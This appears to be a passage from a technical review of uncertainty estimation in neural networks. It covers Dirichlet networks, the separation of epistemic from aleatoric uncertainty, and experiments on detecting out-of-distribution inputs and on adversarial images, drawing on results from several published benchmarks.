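The reference is a frequentist choice, because it measures how much a prediction would vary if someone repeated the data collection. A Bayesian asks what to believe given the one dataset that exists, and the two answers can differ sharply. Suppose a coin has two heads, and someone who doesn't know this tosses it once. Every repetition gives heads, so the estimated chance of heads is always 1 and the reference has no spread. A Bayesian with a flat prior would have the posterior Dir(2, 1), in which the chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.236. Most people would agree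 with the Bayesian, since a single toss reveals little about a coin.

The reference also omits errors that every repetition shares. If a model always predicts 0.7, whatever its training data, the 100 predictions are identical, so the reference width is zero even where the true probability is 0.9. In the half of the range without training data, the spread reflects how differently the networks extrapolate, which depends on their design.

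A Bayesian could therefore dismiss a moderate difference between a Dirichlet network and the reference. The near-certainty of the unpenalised networks is harder to defend, because 100 noisy labels are too few to determine the curve precisely on either view. The variation between runs is also a fault on either view, because the data and the prior stayed the same.

### Training-set size and λ on real images

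Shen and colleagues ran the sample-size test on real images, using Belief Matching, Posterior Networks, Natural Posterior Networks and Prior Networks with the reversed loss. They trained the networks on subsets of different sizes and averaged the mutual information over held-out images from the same source. Accuracy rose as the training sets grew, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never fell to zero.

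This agrees with their formula, which does not depend on the number of examples. At their default λ of 0.0001, the optimum has almost no epistemic uncertainty for any familiar image. A network that reached it would be badly overconfident after a few hundred examples, but with unlimited data the error in its epistemic uncertainty would be tiny. Constant epistemic uncertainty can therefore be too low for small samples, although critics more often object that it doesn't vanish in large ones.

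The result is more surprising for Posterior Networks, whose total evidence equals the number of training examples. But with few examples, the encoder can pack the features more tightly, which raises the density and may make up for the smaller total.

In the second test, Shen and colleagues varied λ and tracked the aleatoric part. The estimate changed with λ, as their formula predicts, even though the randomness of an image's label does not depend on a training setting. Both tests gave similar results on artificial data, with points drawn from three clusters on a plane.

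Liu and colleagues interpret the epistemic part as distributional uncertainty. This interpretation could justify the flat curve in the first test, but it doesn't explain why the aleatoric part should vary with λ.

#### Bootstrap distillation

Shen and colleagues' own method, bootstrap distillation, passed the sample-size test. They trained 100 teacher networks, each on a random 80% of the training set. The student's mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew and eventually approached zero. A Dirichlet model's epistemic uncertainty can therefore respond to the amount of data. Bootstrap distillation differs from the methods that fail the test in its training target, which depends on how much the teachers disagree.

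The test checks whether uncertainty changes in the right direction, but not whether its amount is right. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the data share most of their examples, so the predictions of teachers trained on them should differ less than those of networks trained on fresh datasets. For a simple estimate, such as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, the standard deviation across such subsets is half the standard deviation across fresh samples of the full size. The ratio may be different for neural networks, partly because their random starting weights add some disagreement.

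### Scoring both interventions together

Each estimate can respond to its own kind of uncertainty even when the method fails completely to separate the two. If both the "epistemic" and "aleatoric" estimates were simply the total uncertainty, the first would still fall with more data and the second would still rise with label noise. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) therefore also tested whether each estimate stays constant when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

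They ran two experiments:

- Data size: they trained networks on seven portions of the training set, from 1% to 100%, keeping the classes in proportion. Smaller portions got more epochs so that the networks would not be undertrained.
- Label noise: they shuffled the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples in steps of 10%, leaving the inputs unchanged.

In both experiments accuracy stands in for the true uncertainty, which nobody can observe. If accuracy drops because there is less data, they take the drop as a measure of added epistemic uncertainty. If it drops because of label noise, they take it as added aleatoric uncertainty. Writing r for the correlation between an estimate and the loss of accuracy in the named experiment, their error measure is

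error = ¼ × ( |r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, size) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, size)| + |r(epistemic, noise)| )

A perfect separation scores 0. If both estimates equal the total uncertainty and follow accuracy perfectly, the first two terms are 0 and the last two are 1, so the error is 0.5. Two estimates unrelated to accuracy also score 0.5, so a useful method should score well below 0.5.

De Jong and colleagues compared four ways of sampling networks: Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, DropConnect and Flipout. DropConnect switches off individual weights, and Flipout learns a normal distribution for each weight in selected layers. They combined each method with the entropy split and with an alternative called Gaussian logits, in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit. The average predicted variance gives the aleatoric part, and the variation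 of the means between networks gives the epistemic part.

The table shows the average error over two image datasets, a table of measurements of wines, and recordings of brain signals:

| Sampling method | Entropy split | Gaussian logits |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The entropy split did better with every sampling method, but most of its scores are not far below 0.5. De Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best method, although Flipout has the lowest average error and ensembles with the entropy split did not come first on any of the four datasets. An earlier paper, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), compared the same four sampling methods on regression and on images of facial expressions, and also favoured ensembles.

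#### Where the separation fails

With the entropy split, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as intended, but aleatoric uncertainty rose, which was the main failure. This is likely because networks trained on few examples fit them too confidently, so each network's prediction has too little entropy.

Label noise affected the epistemic part of the entropy split much less. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it stayed fairly constant until all the labels were random, then fell. Networks trained on random labels have nothing to learn and tend to predict nearly equal probabilities for every class, so they disagree little and almost all the total uncertainty is aleatoric. With Gaussian logits, both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose with label noise.

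The clearest success was on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. De Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks from scratch, with four data sizes, four noise levels and a single run. The two epistemic terms of the error were small, at 0.026 and 0.015. The aleatoric part followed label noise almost perfectly, with an error of 0.001, but it also changed with the size of the training set, which it should not do, and the error for that was 0.947. This term accounts for nearly all of the overall error of 0.248.

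Two other measures had higher errors on the same ensemble, 0.407 for variance and 0.419 for the pairwise KL divergence, mainly because their epistemic parts also changed with label noise. For variance, some of this change is expected even under exact Bayesian updating, as in the example of the two coins.

Each term in the error measure is a correlation, so a small but steady drift counts as much as a large one, and the 0.947 does not show how far the aleatoric part moved. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also assumes a linear relation between uncertainty and accuracy. It uses averages over whole datasets, so a good score does not guarantee a correct split for a single image.

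#### Pretraining and other settings

Results for networks trained from scratch may not carry over to pretrained ones. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was very low, and the error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Each estimate also had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. The copies' predictions probably differed too little because the copies started from identical weights.

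The quality of the split also depends on ordinary design settings such as the dropout rate, much as a Dirichlet network's output depends on λ. For Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, the error was lowest when the network switched off 60% of its units, but accuracy began to fall above 50%.

De Jong and colleagues did not include Dirichlet networks, but the optimal outputs derived from the losses suggest what the label-noise experiment might find. With the method of Sensoy et al., label noise alone would increase the estimated epistemic uncertainty. For two classes and unlimited data, switching 10% of the labels would raise mutual information from near zero to 0.07 nats. If the penalty covers the whole Dirichlet, label noise would barely change mutual information, but more data would not lower it either.

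## Experiments on detecting out-of-distribution inputs

The training losses do not constrain α0 on inputs that never occur in training, so only experiments can show how Dirichlet networks respond to them. Researchers usually rank a mixture of in-distribution and OOD images by an uncertainty score and report the AUROC. The score can be a measure of epistemic uncertainty or the entropy of the mean prediction, which measures total uncertainty. If both scores detect OOD images equally well, splitting the uncertainty has not helped with this task.

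### Early results for Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with four sources of OOD images: house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN), and photographs of other objects (TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100). They compared it with an ordinary network and with Monte Carlo dropout applied to that network. The table gives the AUROC for each score:

| OOD images | Ordinary network: entropy | Dropout: entropy | Dropout: mutual information | Prior Network: entropy | Prior Network: mutual information | Prior Network: differential entropy |
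|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.837 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| LSUN | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.958 |

The Prior Network did best on every dataset, but its three scores hardly differed. Plain entropy worked so well because the training target for OOD images is the flat Dirichlet, whose mean gives every class the same probability. A network that has learned this target therefore also has high total uncertainty on such images.

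The comparison also favoured the Prior Network, because it was the only one of the three networks trained on CIFAR-100 images as examples of OOD inputs. Its improvement over the ordinary network's entropy was largest on CIFAR-100, at 0.085, and smallest on LSUN, at 0.030.

With dropout, mutual information was worse than entropy at detecting out-of-distribution inputs on all four datasets. Malinin and Gales took this as a sign that Bayesian methods make it hard to control how much the sampled networks' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs.

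#### Noisy digits

Malinin and Gales suspected that the three scores agreed because the classes in these datasets are easy to tell apart. They first tested this on artificial data, using three classes of points drawn from normal distributions on a plane. When the classes were well separated, the entropy and the differential entropy of a small Prior Network were both low near the training data and high elsewhere. When the classes overlapped, entropy was also high in the overlap, so high entropy could mean either that a point was ambiguous between classes or that it was far from the training data. Differential entropy stayed low over all the training data, including the overlap.

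They then repeated the test with handwritten digits as the familiar images and letters from many alphabets as the OOD images. To make the digits ambiguous, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the network's inputs in both training and testing. Pixel values run only from −1 to 1, so this is very strong noise.

| Score | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network: entropy | 0.988 | 0.584 |
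| Dropout: mutual information | 0.993 | 0.791 |
| Prior Network: mutual information | 0.995 | 0.223 |
| Prior Network: differential entropy | 1.000 | 0.998 |

An AUROC of 0.223 is far worse than guessing, because it means the noisy digit had higher mutual information than the letter in about 78% of pairs. Malinin and Gales attribute entropy's failure to the overlap between classes, but they don't explain why mutual information was usually higher for the noisy digits, and in their artificial example they compare only entropy and differential entropy.

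The fault that they corrected a year later, by reversing the KL divergence, is a likely cause. In the earlier example with two equally common labels, it affects mutual information but not differential entropy:

| Input | Output | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but ambiguous, original loss | Dir(0.21, 0.21) | 0.457 | −1.9 |
| Familiar but ambiguous, reversed loss | Dir(51, 51) | 0.005 | −1.6 |
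| OOD | Dir(1, 1) | 0.193 | 0 |

Differential entropy ranks the OOD input as the most uncertain under either loss, but only because it is low both for a sharp peak in the centre and for a density concentrated in the corners. The digit network's loss had no cross-entropy term to offset the fault. If this explanation is right, the experiment is evidence against the original loss, not against mutual information, since both measures would rank the inputs correctly under the reversed loss.

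### Images altered to mislead the network

By 2020, Dirichlet networks had a reputation as strong OOD detectors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) wrote that the uncertainty measures of these networks were better than the confidence of ordinary networks. They cited results for Prior Networks and for Posterior Networks, which members of the group had developed. They then asked whether Dirichlet networks would still perform as well after small, deliberate changes to the inputs.

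The experiments tested four kinds of Dirichlet network: Posterior Networks, Prior Networks with the reversed loss, the method of Sensoy et al., and student networks distilled from an ensemble. In a label attack, the attacker searches for a small change to the image that makes the network predict the wrong class. The attack radius limits the size of the change.

The first experiment tested whether low differential entropy still indicated a correct prediction under attack. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.93 and 0.99 for the four networks. At an attack radius of 0.5 it was between 0.08 and 0.38, and at a radius of 4 it was at most 0.03. Part of this drop reflects lost accuracy, because the score from guessing is about equal to the share of predictions that are correct, and that share also falls sharply under attack.

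In their second experiment, Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether the networks could detect the attacked images. These images often had about the same uncertainty as the originals, even though they do not occur naturally. In one example, the network classified an attacked picture of a frog as a deer or a bird, with a precision as high as before the attack or higher. The networks did better against a weaker form of attack, and Posterior Networks detected large changes better in tables of measurements than in images.

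A successful attack can leave the precision high partly because of how the output layer works. In the method of Sensoy et al. and in Posterior Networks, the mean prediction can be confident only if the precision is high, whether or not the predicted class is correct. An attack that makes the network confident in the wrong class must therefore also raise the evidence for that class.

Kopetzki and colleagues also introduced uncertainty attacks, which target the uncertainty score instead of the predicted class. These attacks could make OOD inputs look familiar and familiar inputs look OOD, so the networks did not reliably detect OOD inputs under attack. A high AUROC on ordinary test images is little evidence of robustness to such attacks, because it averages over images not chosen to fool the network.

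### Comparing the methods under one protocol

Shen and colleagues trained the main types of Dirichlet network again, this time under shared conditions. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as familiar data. The OOD images were house numbers, clothing, TinyImageNet photographs and corrupted versions of the familiar images. The table gives averages over these four sources for CIFAR-10, calculated from their results over five runs:

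| Method | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reversed loss | 0.760 | 0.798 |
| Belief Matching | 0.943 | 0.941 |
| Posterior Network | 0.918 | 0.927 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.200 | 0.630 |
| Method of Sensoy et al. | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Student of an ensemble | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| Student of dropout samples | 0.878 | 0.911 |
| Student of bootstrap networks | 0.949 | 0.945 |

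Belief Matching did better than the methods that add OOD training data or a density, though it uses neither. The bootstrap student had the highest average, slightly above Belief Matching's.

The benefit of distillation was clearer on CIFAR-100. The ensemble's student had an average AUROC of 0.757 with mutual information and 0.809 with differential entropy, while Belief Matching had 0.706 and 0.679. But the choice of teacher matters, since the student of dropout samples averaged only 0.588 with mutual information. Shen and colleagues found that bootstrap distillation improved as they increased the number of teachers from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100, though training also took more computation.

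With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the OOD training set and house numbers as the test set, the Prior Network's differential entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.776, compared with the 0.985 that Malinin and Gales had reported for their first version of the network. Shen and colleagues trace much of the difference to batch normalisation, and detection improved when they removed it.

Their results on CIFAR-100 also suggest a problem with training. The OOD training set was TinyImageNet, which was also one of the four test sources. The Prior Network should have detected TinyImageNet photographs best, but it did worst on them, with an AUROC of 0.616 by mutual information. The other three sources scored between 0.729 and 0.748.

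The Natural Posterior Network's AUROC of 0.200 means it usually assigned lower mutual information to OOD images than to familiar ones. No Dirichlet parameter in this method is below 1, so mutual information mostly falls as the precision rises, and the network's density must usually have been higher for the OOD images. The score was still informative, since reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.800, but a user could not know in advance to reverse it.

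#### Smaller penalties detect better

Shen and colleagues also varied the penalty weight λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Smaller values always improved detection. By the theorem on the optimum, the target precision for in-distribution inputs is K + 1/λ, so a smaller λ sets a much higher target, regardless of training set size. The best λ for detection is therefore not chosen to represent how much the network has learned from its data.

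### The precision as an energy score

Shen and colleagues explain these results by comparing Dirichlet networks with an OOD detector that makes no claim to measure epistemic uncertainty. That detector uses an ordinary classifier and gives each input an energy score, calculated from its logits z_k:

energy = −ln Σ exp(z_k)

If α_k = exp(z_k), as in a Prior Network, the α_k sum to α0 and the energy is −ln α0, so low energy corresponds to high precision.

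The detector's training loss combines cross-entropy, which trains the network to classify, with two penalties. One applies to familiar inputs whose energy is above a threshold, and the other applies to OOD inputs whose energy is below a second, higher threshold. Setting these thresholds to −ln ν and −ln K, where ν = 1/λ, gives almost the same training targets as a Prior Network with a large ν: accurate class probabilities, a precision near ν for familiar inputs, and a precision near K for OOD inputs.

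For ten classes, the optimal precisions give these energies:

| λ | Familiar: α0 | Familiar: energy | OOD: α0 | OOD: energy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | −3.0 | 10 | −2.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | −9.2 | 10 | −2.3 | 6.9 |

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so either row would give perfect detection if the network met its targets exactly. Real networks miss their targets by varying amounts, and a gap of 0.7 leaves much less room for error than one of 6.9. This may be why a smaller λ helps.

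On this account, detection can succeed even if the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is meaningless. A network trained on 500 photographs could learn a precision of 10,010 for familiar images and 10 for OOD ones. It would detect the OOD images perfectly, and vacuity and mutual information would both work well as detectors, but 10,010 would not measure evidence in any useful sense.

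Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet loss itself was important by replacing it with a simple squared error on the logarithms of the parameters:

loss = Σ [ln α_k − ln(1 + ν·y_k)]²

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This loss involves no Dirichlet distribution, but networks trained with it detected OOD images about as well. The two losses have nearly the same optimum when an input's label is certain, but different optima when the input is ambiguous. With ten classes, ν = 10,000 and two equally likely labels, the optimal precision is about 208 under the squared error and 10,010 under the original loss. CIFAR images are mostly unambiguous, so the experiment could not show much of this difference.

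Among the Dirichlet networks, Prior Networks are the most comparable to the energy detector because only they have a loss term that lowers α0 on unfamiliar inputs.

### The probly benchmark on ImageNet

CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and fall into at most 100 classes. Hofman and colleagues used their software package, probly, to run a larger test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They took a standard 50-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, adapted it to each uncertainty method and trained it for another 20 epochs. They repeated this three times for each method.

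The OOD images came in two groups:

- Near: SSB-hard, which contains classes that are easily confused with those of ImageNet, and NINCO, a collection in which people checked every image to make sure that it contained no ImageNet class.
- Far: iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, and Textures, which contains close-ups of patterned surfaces.

For each pair of datasets, Hofman and colleagues reduced the larger one at random until both had the same size. They then scored every image with the epistemic measure that each method's original paper proposes. For the method of Sensoy et al. and for Posterior Networks, they used vacuity. They ran similar tests with CIFAR-10 and a smaller network trained from scratch. These are some of the results:

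| Method | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper around the same ensemble | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
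| Method of Sensoy et al. | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Natural Posterior Network | Not reported | Not reported | 0.256 | 0.220 |

The Dirichlet networks did worse than the single ordinary network in every column. On ImageNet, the Posterior Network was the worst of the 24 entries in both groups and only slightly better than guessing. The method of Sensoy et al. was seventh from the bottom on near OOD images and sixth from the bottom on far ones. The Natural Posterior Network ranked most CIFAR-10 pairs in the wrong order, as it had for Shen and colleagues, so the failure is unlikely to be specific to one implementation.

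The deep ensemble beat the single network by 0.041 on far OOD images but by only 0.006 on near ones. Its members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in later training, which probably reduced their disagreement. On CIFAR-10, where the members had different starting weights, the ensemble's advantage on near OOD images was 0.029.

The choice of uncertainty measure affects OOD detection even when the underlying predictions are the same. The credal wrapper uses the ten networks of the deep ensemble without further training. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns, and it forms the set of all probability vectors within these limits. Its epistemic score is the difference between the largest and smallest entropy in that set. This score detected OOD images better than the ensemble's mutual information in all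 four columns.

Hofman and colleagues present the poor results of Dirichlet networks as further evidence for the theoretical critiques. The results only loosely support those critiques, because the proofs about the training losses concern familiar inputs and do not predict a low AUROC. They are evidence against the practical claim that Dirichlet networks trained without OOD data detect unfamiliar inputs well.

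The reported results do not include Prior Networks or distilled Dirichlet networks, so the benchmark does not test training on OOD examples or learning from an ensemble at ImageNet scale. Hofman and colleagues took the settings for most methods from the original papers, which had often used much smaller datasets, so better settings might exist for ImageNet.

### Why detection fails

#### Unconstrained precision far from the data

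In a network that outputs α directly, the precision need not fall as inputs move away from the training data. Far enough out along any straight line, a ReLU network becomes a linear function, so its logits may keep rising. If α_k is the exponential of a logit, raising that logit by 10 multiplies α_k by about 22,000. An input far from the training data can therefore receive far more evidence than any training example.

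Shen and colleagues observed a similar failure with points drawn from clusters on a plane. Belief Matching could not distinguish the area containing the training data from the area outside it. Prior Networks, which use OOD examples, and Posterior Networks, which use density estimates, did better on this task, so both techniques can help when the data have only two dimensions.

#### The choice of OOD examples

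Training on OOD examples sets the precision only in the regions where those examples lie. For example, in Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-10 experiments, CIFAR-100 was the hardest of the four OOD sources for the ordinary network to detect, but the Prior Network, which had trained on CIFAR-100, detected it better than it detected LSUN or TinyImageNet.

Shen and colleagues encountered a second difficulty in their experiments: even OOD images from the source used in training can be hard to detect. They report that the losses for familiar and OOD images conflicted and fluctuated strongly during training, so they selected the final Prior Network by its classification accuracy, which doesn't measure how well it detects OOD images.

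#### Densities with many features

Posterior Networks avoid training on OOD examples by deriving the evidence from a density, but with many features this density can be very low even for typical inputs. Hofman and colleagues used 16 latent features for ImageNet, which has about 1,281 training images per class. Suppose the features of one class follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.4. The evidence for that class is about 1,230 at its centre. A typical image of the class differs somewhat from the centre in every feature, and the resulting reductions in density multiply, so its evidence is only about 0.4. The flat prior contributes a precision of 1,000, so the vacuity of this typical image is 0.9996, almost the same as for an input with no evidence at all.

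Small differences in spread between classes also have large effects. If another class has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.4, all its evidence values are 100 times as large. An unfamiliar image on the outskirts of this tighter class can then receive more evidence than a typical image of the looser one, so vacuity ranks the two in the wrong order. The actual densities are more flexible than this example, but they have the same sensitivity to scale.

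#### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Even a perfect density can't detect unfamiliar inputs if the encoder gives them the same features as familiar ones, as in the earlier example of a network that classifies objects by shape and ignores colour. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with two latent features so that they could plot them. As intended, the density gave low uncertainty where the training images lay and high uncertainty elsewhere. But the OOD images fell in the same region as the training images, so they also got low uncertainty. The plot shows that the failure was in the encoder, although Shen and colleagues present it as a weakness of density estimation.

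DDU, another method in the probly benchmark, is designed to prevent this. It restricts the network during training so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and uses the density as its score. On far OOD images for ImageNet, DDU had an AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.564 for the Posterior Network. Both methods rely on a density over features, so the use of a density does not by itself explain the Posterior Network's failure. The two methods also differ in the type of density and the number of features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder.

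DDU was much weaker on near OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.777 for the single network. A photograph of an animal that closely resembles an ImageNet class may have nearly the same features as that class, even if the encoder preserves distances.

#### Familiar images without evidence

Detection also fails if the network assigns too little evidence to familiar images. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) shows that this can happen in the method of Sensoy et al. because some training examples stop contributing to learning. The training signal for each raw output of the network is the rate at which the loss changes with the evidence, multiplied by the rate at which the evidence changes with that output. With ReLU, the second rate is zero whenever the raw output is negative. If all the raw outputs for an image are negative, the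 network assigns it no evidence and learns nothing from its label.

For example, when an image has no evidence for any of ten classes, adding evidence for the correct class would lower the expected squared error at a rate of 0.19 per unit. ReLU multiplies this gradient by zero, so the image keeps a vacuity of 1, the value intended for OOD images, unless updates from other images change its outputs.

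Smoother functions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because their slopes also approach zero as the evidence does. The first slope also shrinks as the number of classes grows. By the same calculation, it is 0.002 with 1,000 classes, about a hundredth of its value with ten. This may help explain why the method does relatively well on small tasks.

Pandey and colleagues report that a network with ReLU and the squared-error loss classified about 36% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary network. They add a loss term that rewards evidence for the correct class even on images where the network assigns it none, which restores a training signal for those images. The term addresses evidence that is too low on familiar images but does not directly lower the evidence on unfamiliar ones.

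### Whether detection is a fair test

Exact Bayesian inference can assign almost no epistemic uncertainty to an out-of-distribution input, even though OOD detection is used as a test on the grounds that an input from a new source is a typical case of ignorance. Suppose a model assumes that the probability of one iris species rises steadily with petal length, and it has learned from thousands of flowers with petals between 1 and 7 centimetres long. For a petal of 70 centimetres, every plausible version of the model gives that species a probability close to 1, so the epistemic uncertainty is almost zero. The model's assumption causes this failure, and mutual information does not detect it because it measures only the uncertainty that remains within the model.

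A method can also detect OOD inputs well without measuring epistemic uncertainty, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's early results showed. Temperature scaling only divides a single network's logits by one constant, so it cannot represent uncertainty about the predicted probabilities. Yet in tests by Hofman and colleagues, it detected near OOD images on ImageNet slightly better than the deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, with an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.783.

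A more basic problem is that many OOD images belong to none of the classes. If a digit classifier is given a letter, no probability vector π over the ten digits is correct, so it is unclear what its uncertainty would be about. It would be more useful to report that the image is not a digit, but that is a different task from estimating uncertainty about which digit an image shows.

Corrupted images avoid this difficulty because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Shen and colleagues included such images, and the results varied widely. With mutual information as the uncertainty score, Belief Matching had an AUROC of 0.988 for corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.648 for corrupted CIFAR-100 images. A higher AUROC is not always better, though. If the network still classifies the blurred dog reliably, its uncertainty about the label should stay low, and this would lower the AUROC.

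Errors in the test data also make the AUROC a less accurate measure of OOD detection. NINCO exists because earlier OOD collections contained images of ImageNet classes. If 10% of the supposed OOD images show familiar classes, a score that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images will have an AUROC of only 0.95, because it ranks the mislabelled images against the in-distribution ones no better than chance.

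None of this matters much to someone who needs to filter out unfamiliar inputs. They can test a score on the kinds of inputs they expect and compare it with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions, which requires no extra computation. To test whether a score measures epistemic uncertainty, a researcher would need unfamiliar inputs that still have a correct label, and would have to check whether training on more data of the same kind improves predictions most for the inputs with the highest scores.

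## Benchmarks that test both parts at once

An OOD test checks only whether a score rises on unfamiliar inputs, so total uncertainty can pass it even if it is never split. For the split to be useful, the aleatoric part must also rise with real ambiguity, and the epistemic part must not. De Jong and colleagues give a practical reason. If a prediction is uncertain because the network never learned about the object in a photograph, a person may be able to name it. If something hides the object, a person cannot name it either, and someone has to take another photograph. The user cannot decide between these responses from a score that rises in both cases.

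Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, call two estimates disentangled if each has a high rank correlation with the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure and a low one with the other kind. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Mucsányi and colleagues tested epistemic estimates on OOD detection and aleatoric estimates against disagreement among human annotators.

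### Human disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

The datasets ImageNet-ReaL and CIFAR-10H provide labels from several annotators per image for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The entropy of an image's labels measures its ambiguity, and is zero if all annotators choose the same class.

With few annotators, this measure is very noisy. If 90% of people would call an animal a wolf and 10% would call it a husky, five annotators will all agree 59% of the time, and the image will then look unambiguous. Many images therefore tie at zero, which keeps even a perfect estimate from reaching a rank correlation of 1. Mucsányi and colleagues also tried a simpler test, based only on whether the annotators disagreed at all. On ImageNet, this changed the ranking of the methods considerably.

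Annotators can also disagree because they lack knowledge. Someone who cannot tell two breeds of dog apart may guess, even if the photograph is clear enough for an expert. Hofman and colleagues set this problem aside by treating annotation as part of the process that generates the data, so the annotators' guesses count as randomness that the network has to predict. This works best if the same process also produced the training labels, but ImageNet-ReaL is a later relabelling of ImageNet's validation images.

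Ambiguity also depends on the information available to the annotator or network. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition*, give the example of a diagnosis that becomes less uncertain as doctors add scans to blood tests. If annotators see a sharper image than the network receives, their votes understate the ambiguity of the network's input.

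### Nineteen methods on two datasets

Mucsányi and colleagues reimplemented 19 methods and tested them on 13 tasks. One task was OOD detection, four compared the methods with human labels, and one was classification accuracy. The other seven concerned the network's own errors, for example whether it could predict them or avoid them by abstaining. For ImageNet, they adapted a pretrained 50-layer network to 18 of the methods and trained it for another 50 epochs. They left out the remaining method because it was too unstable and needed too much memory. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks from scratch.

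Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy split applies to them. They include deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, the method of Sensoy et al. and Posterior Networks. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, so an image with a high value for one part usually had a high value for the other.

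Some correlation is to be expected, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones. A network sees fewer examples of them and should know less about them. To estimate how much correlation the data make inevitable, Mucsányi and colleagues used a second split, the Bregman decomposition, which divides a network's expected loss into three parts:

- the randomness of the label, taken from the human votes
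- the variation among the plausible predictions, which is the epistemic part
- the bias, or the distance from the central prediction to the true label distribution

They then compared the human votes with the second part, and separately with the third:

| Rank correlation between | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The two parts of the entropy split | 0.78 to 0.99 | At least 0.93 for 11 of 12 methods |
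| Human disagreement and variation among predictions | At most 0.45 | At most 0.39 |
| Human disagreement and bias | 0.45 to 0.52 | Above 0.59 |

Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the data explain a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet and that the rest comes from a fault in the formulas.

The figure of 0.45 is a rough estimate, not a limit. Noise in the human votes lowers it. If the votes had a correlation of 0.6 with the true ambiguity and their errors were independent, a true correlation of 0.75 would be measured as 0.45. The figure also relies on each network's own epistemic estimate, and is too high if that estimate wrongly responds to ambiguity. Bias is also a lack of knowledge, so defining epistemic uncertainty to include it would make more of the correlation inevitable, especially on CIFAR-10.

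### Whether a high correlation is a failure

De Jong and colleagues reject the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates as a test, because if the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too.

This defence works for two estimates with a correlation of 0.78, which could both be very accurate if the true uncertainties have a correlation of 0.45. A correlation behaves like the cosine of an angle, so the true uncertainties are about 63° apart and the estimates 39° apart. Splitting the 24° difference equally puts each estimate only 12° from the quantity it is meant to measure, which is a correlation of 0.98. Estimates with a correlation of 0.99 are only 8° apart, so at least one must have a correlation of 0.89 or less with its target. That is still not a poor estimate, but the two estimates would rank the images in almost the same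 order, so a user would gain little from having both.

De Jong and colleagues also suspect that pretraining affected the ImageNet results, since they found much worse separation in fine-tuned networks than in networks trained from scratch. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where Mucsányi and colleagues trained from scratch.

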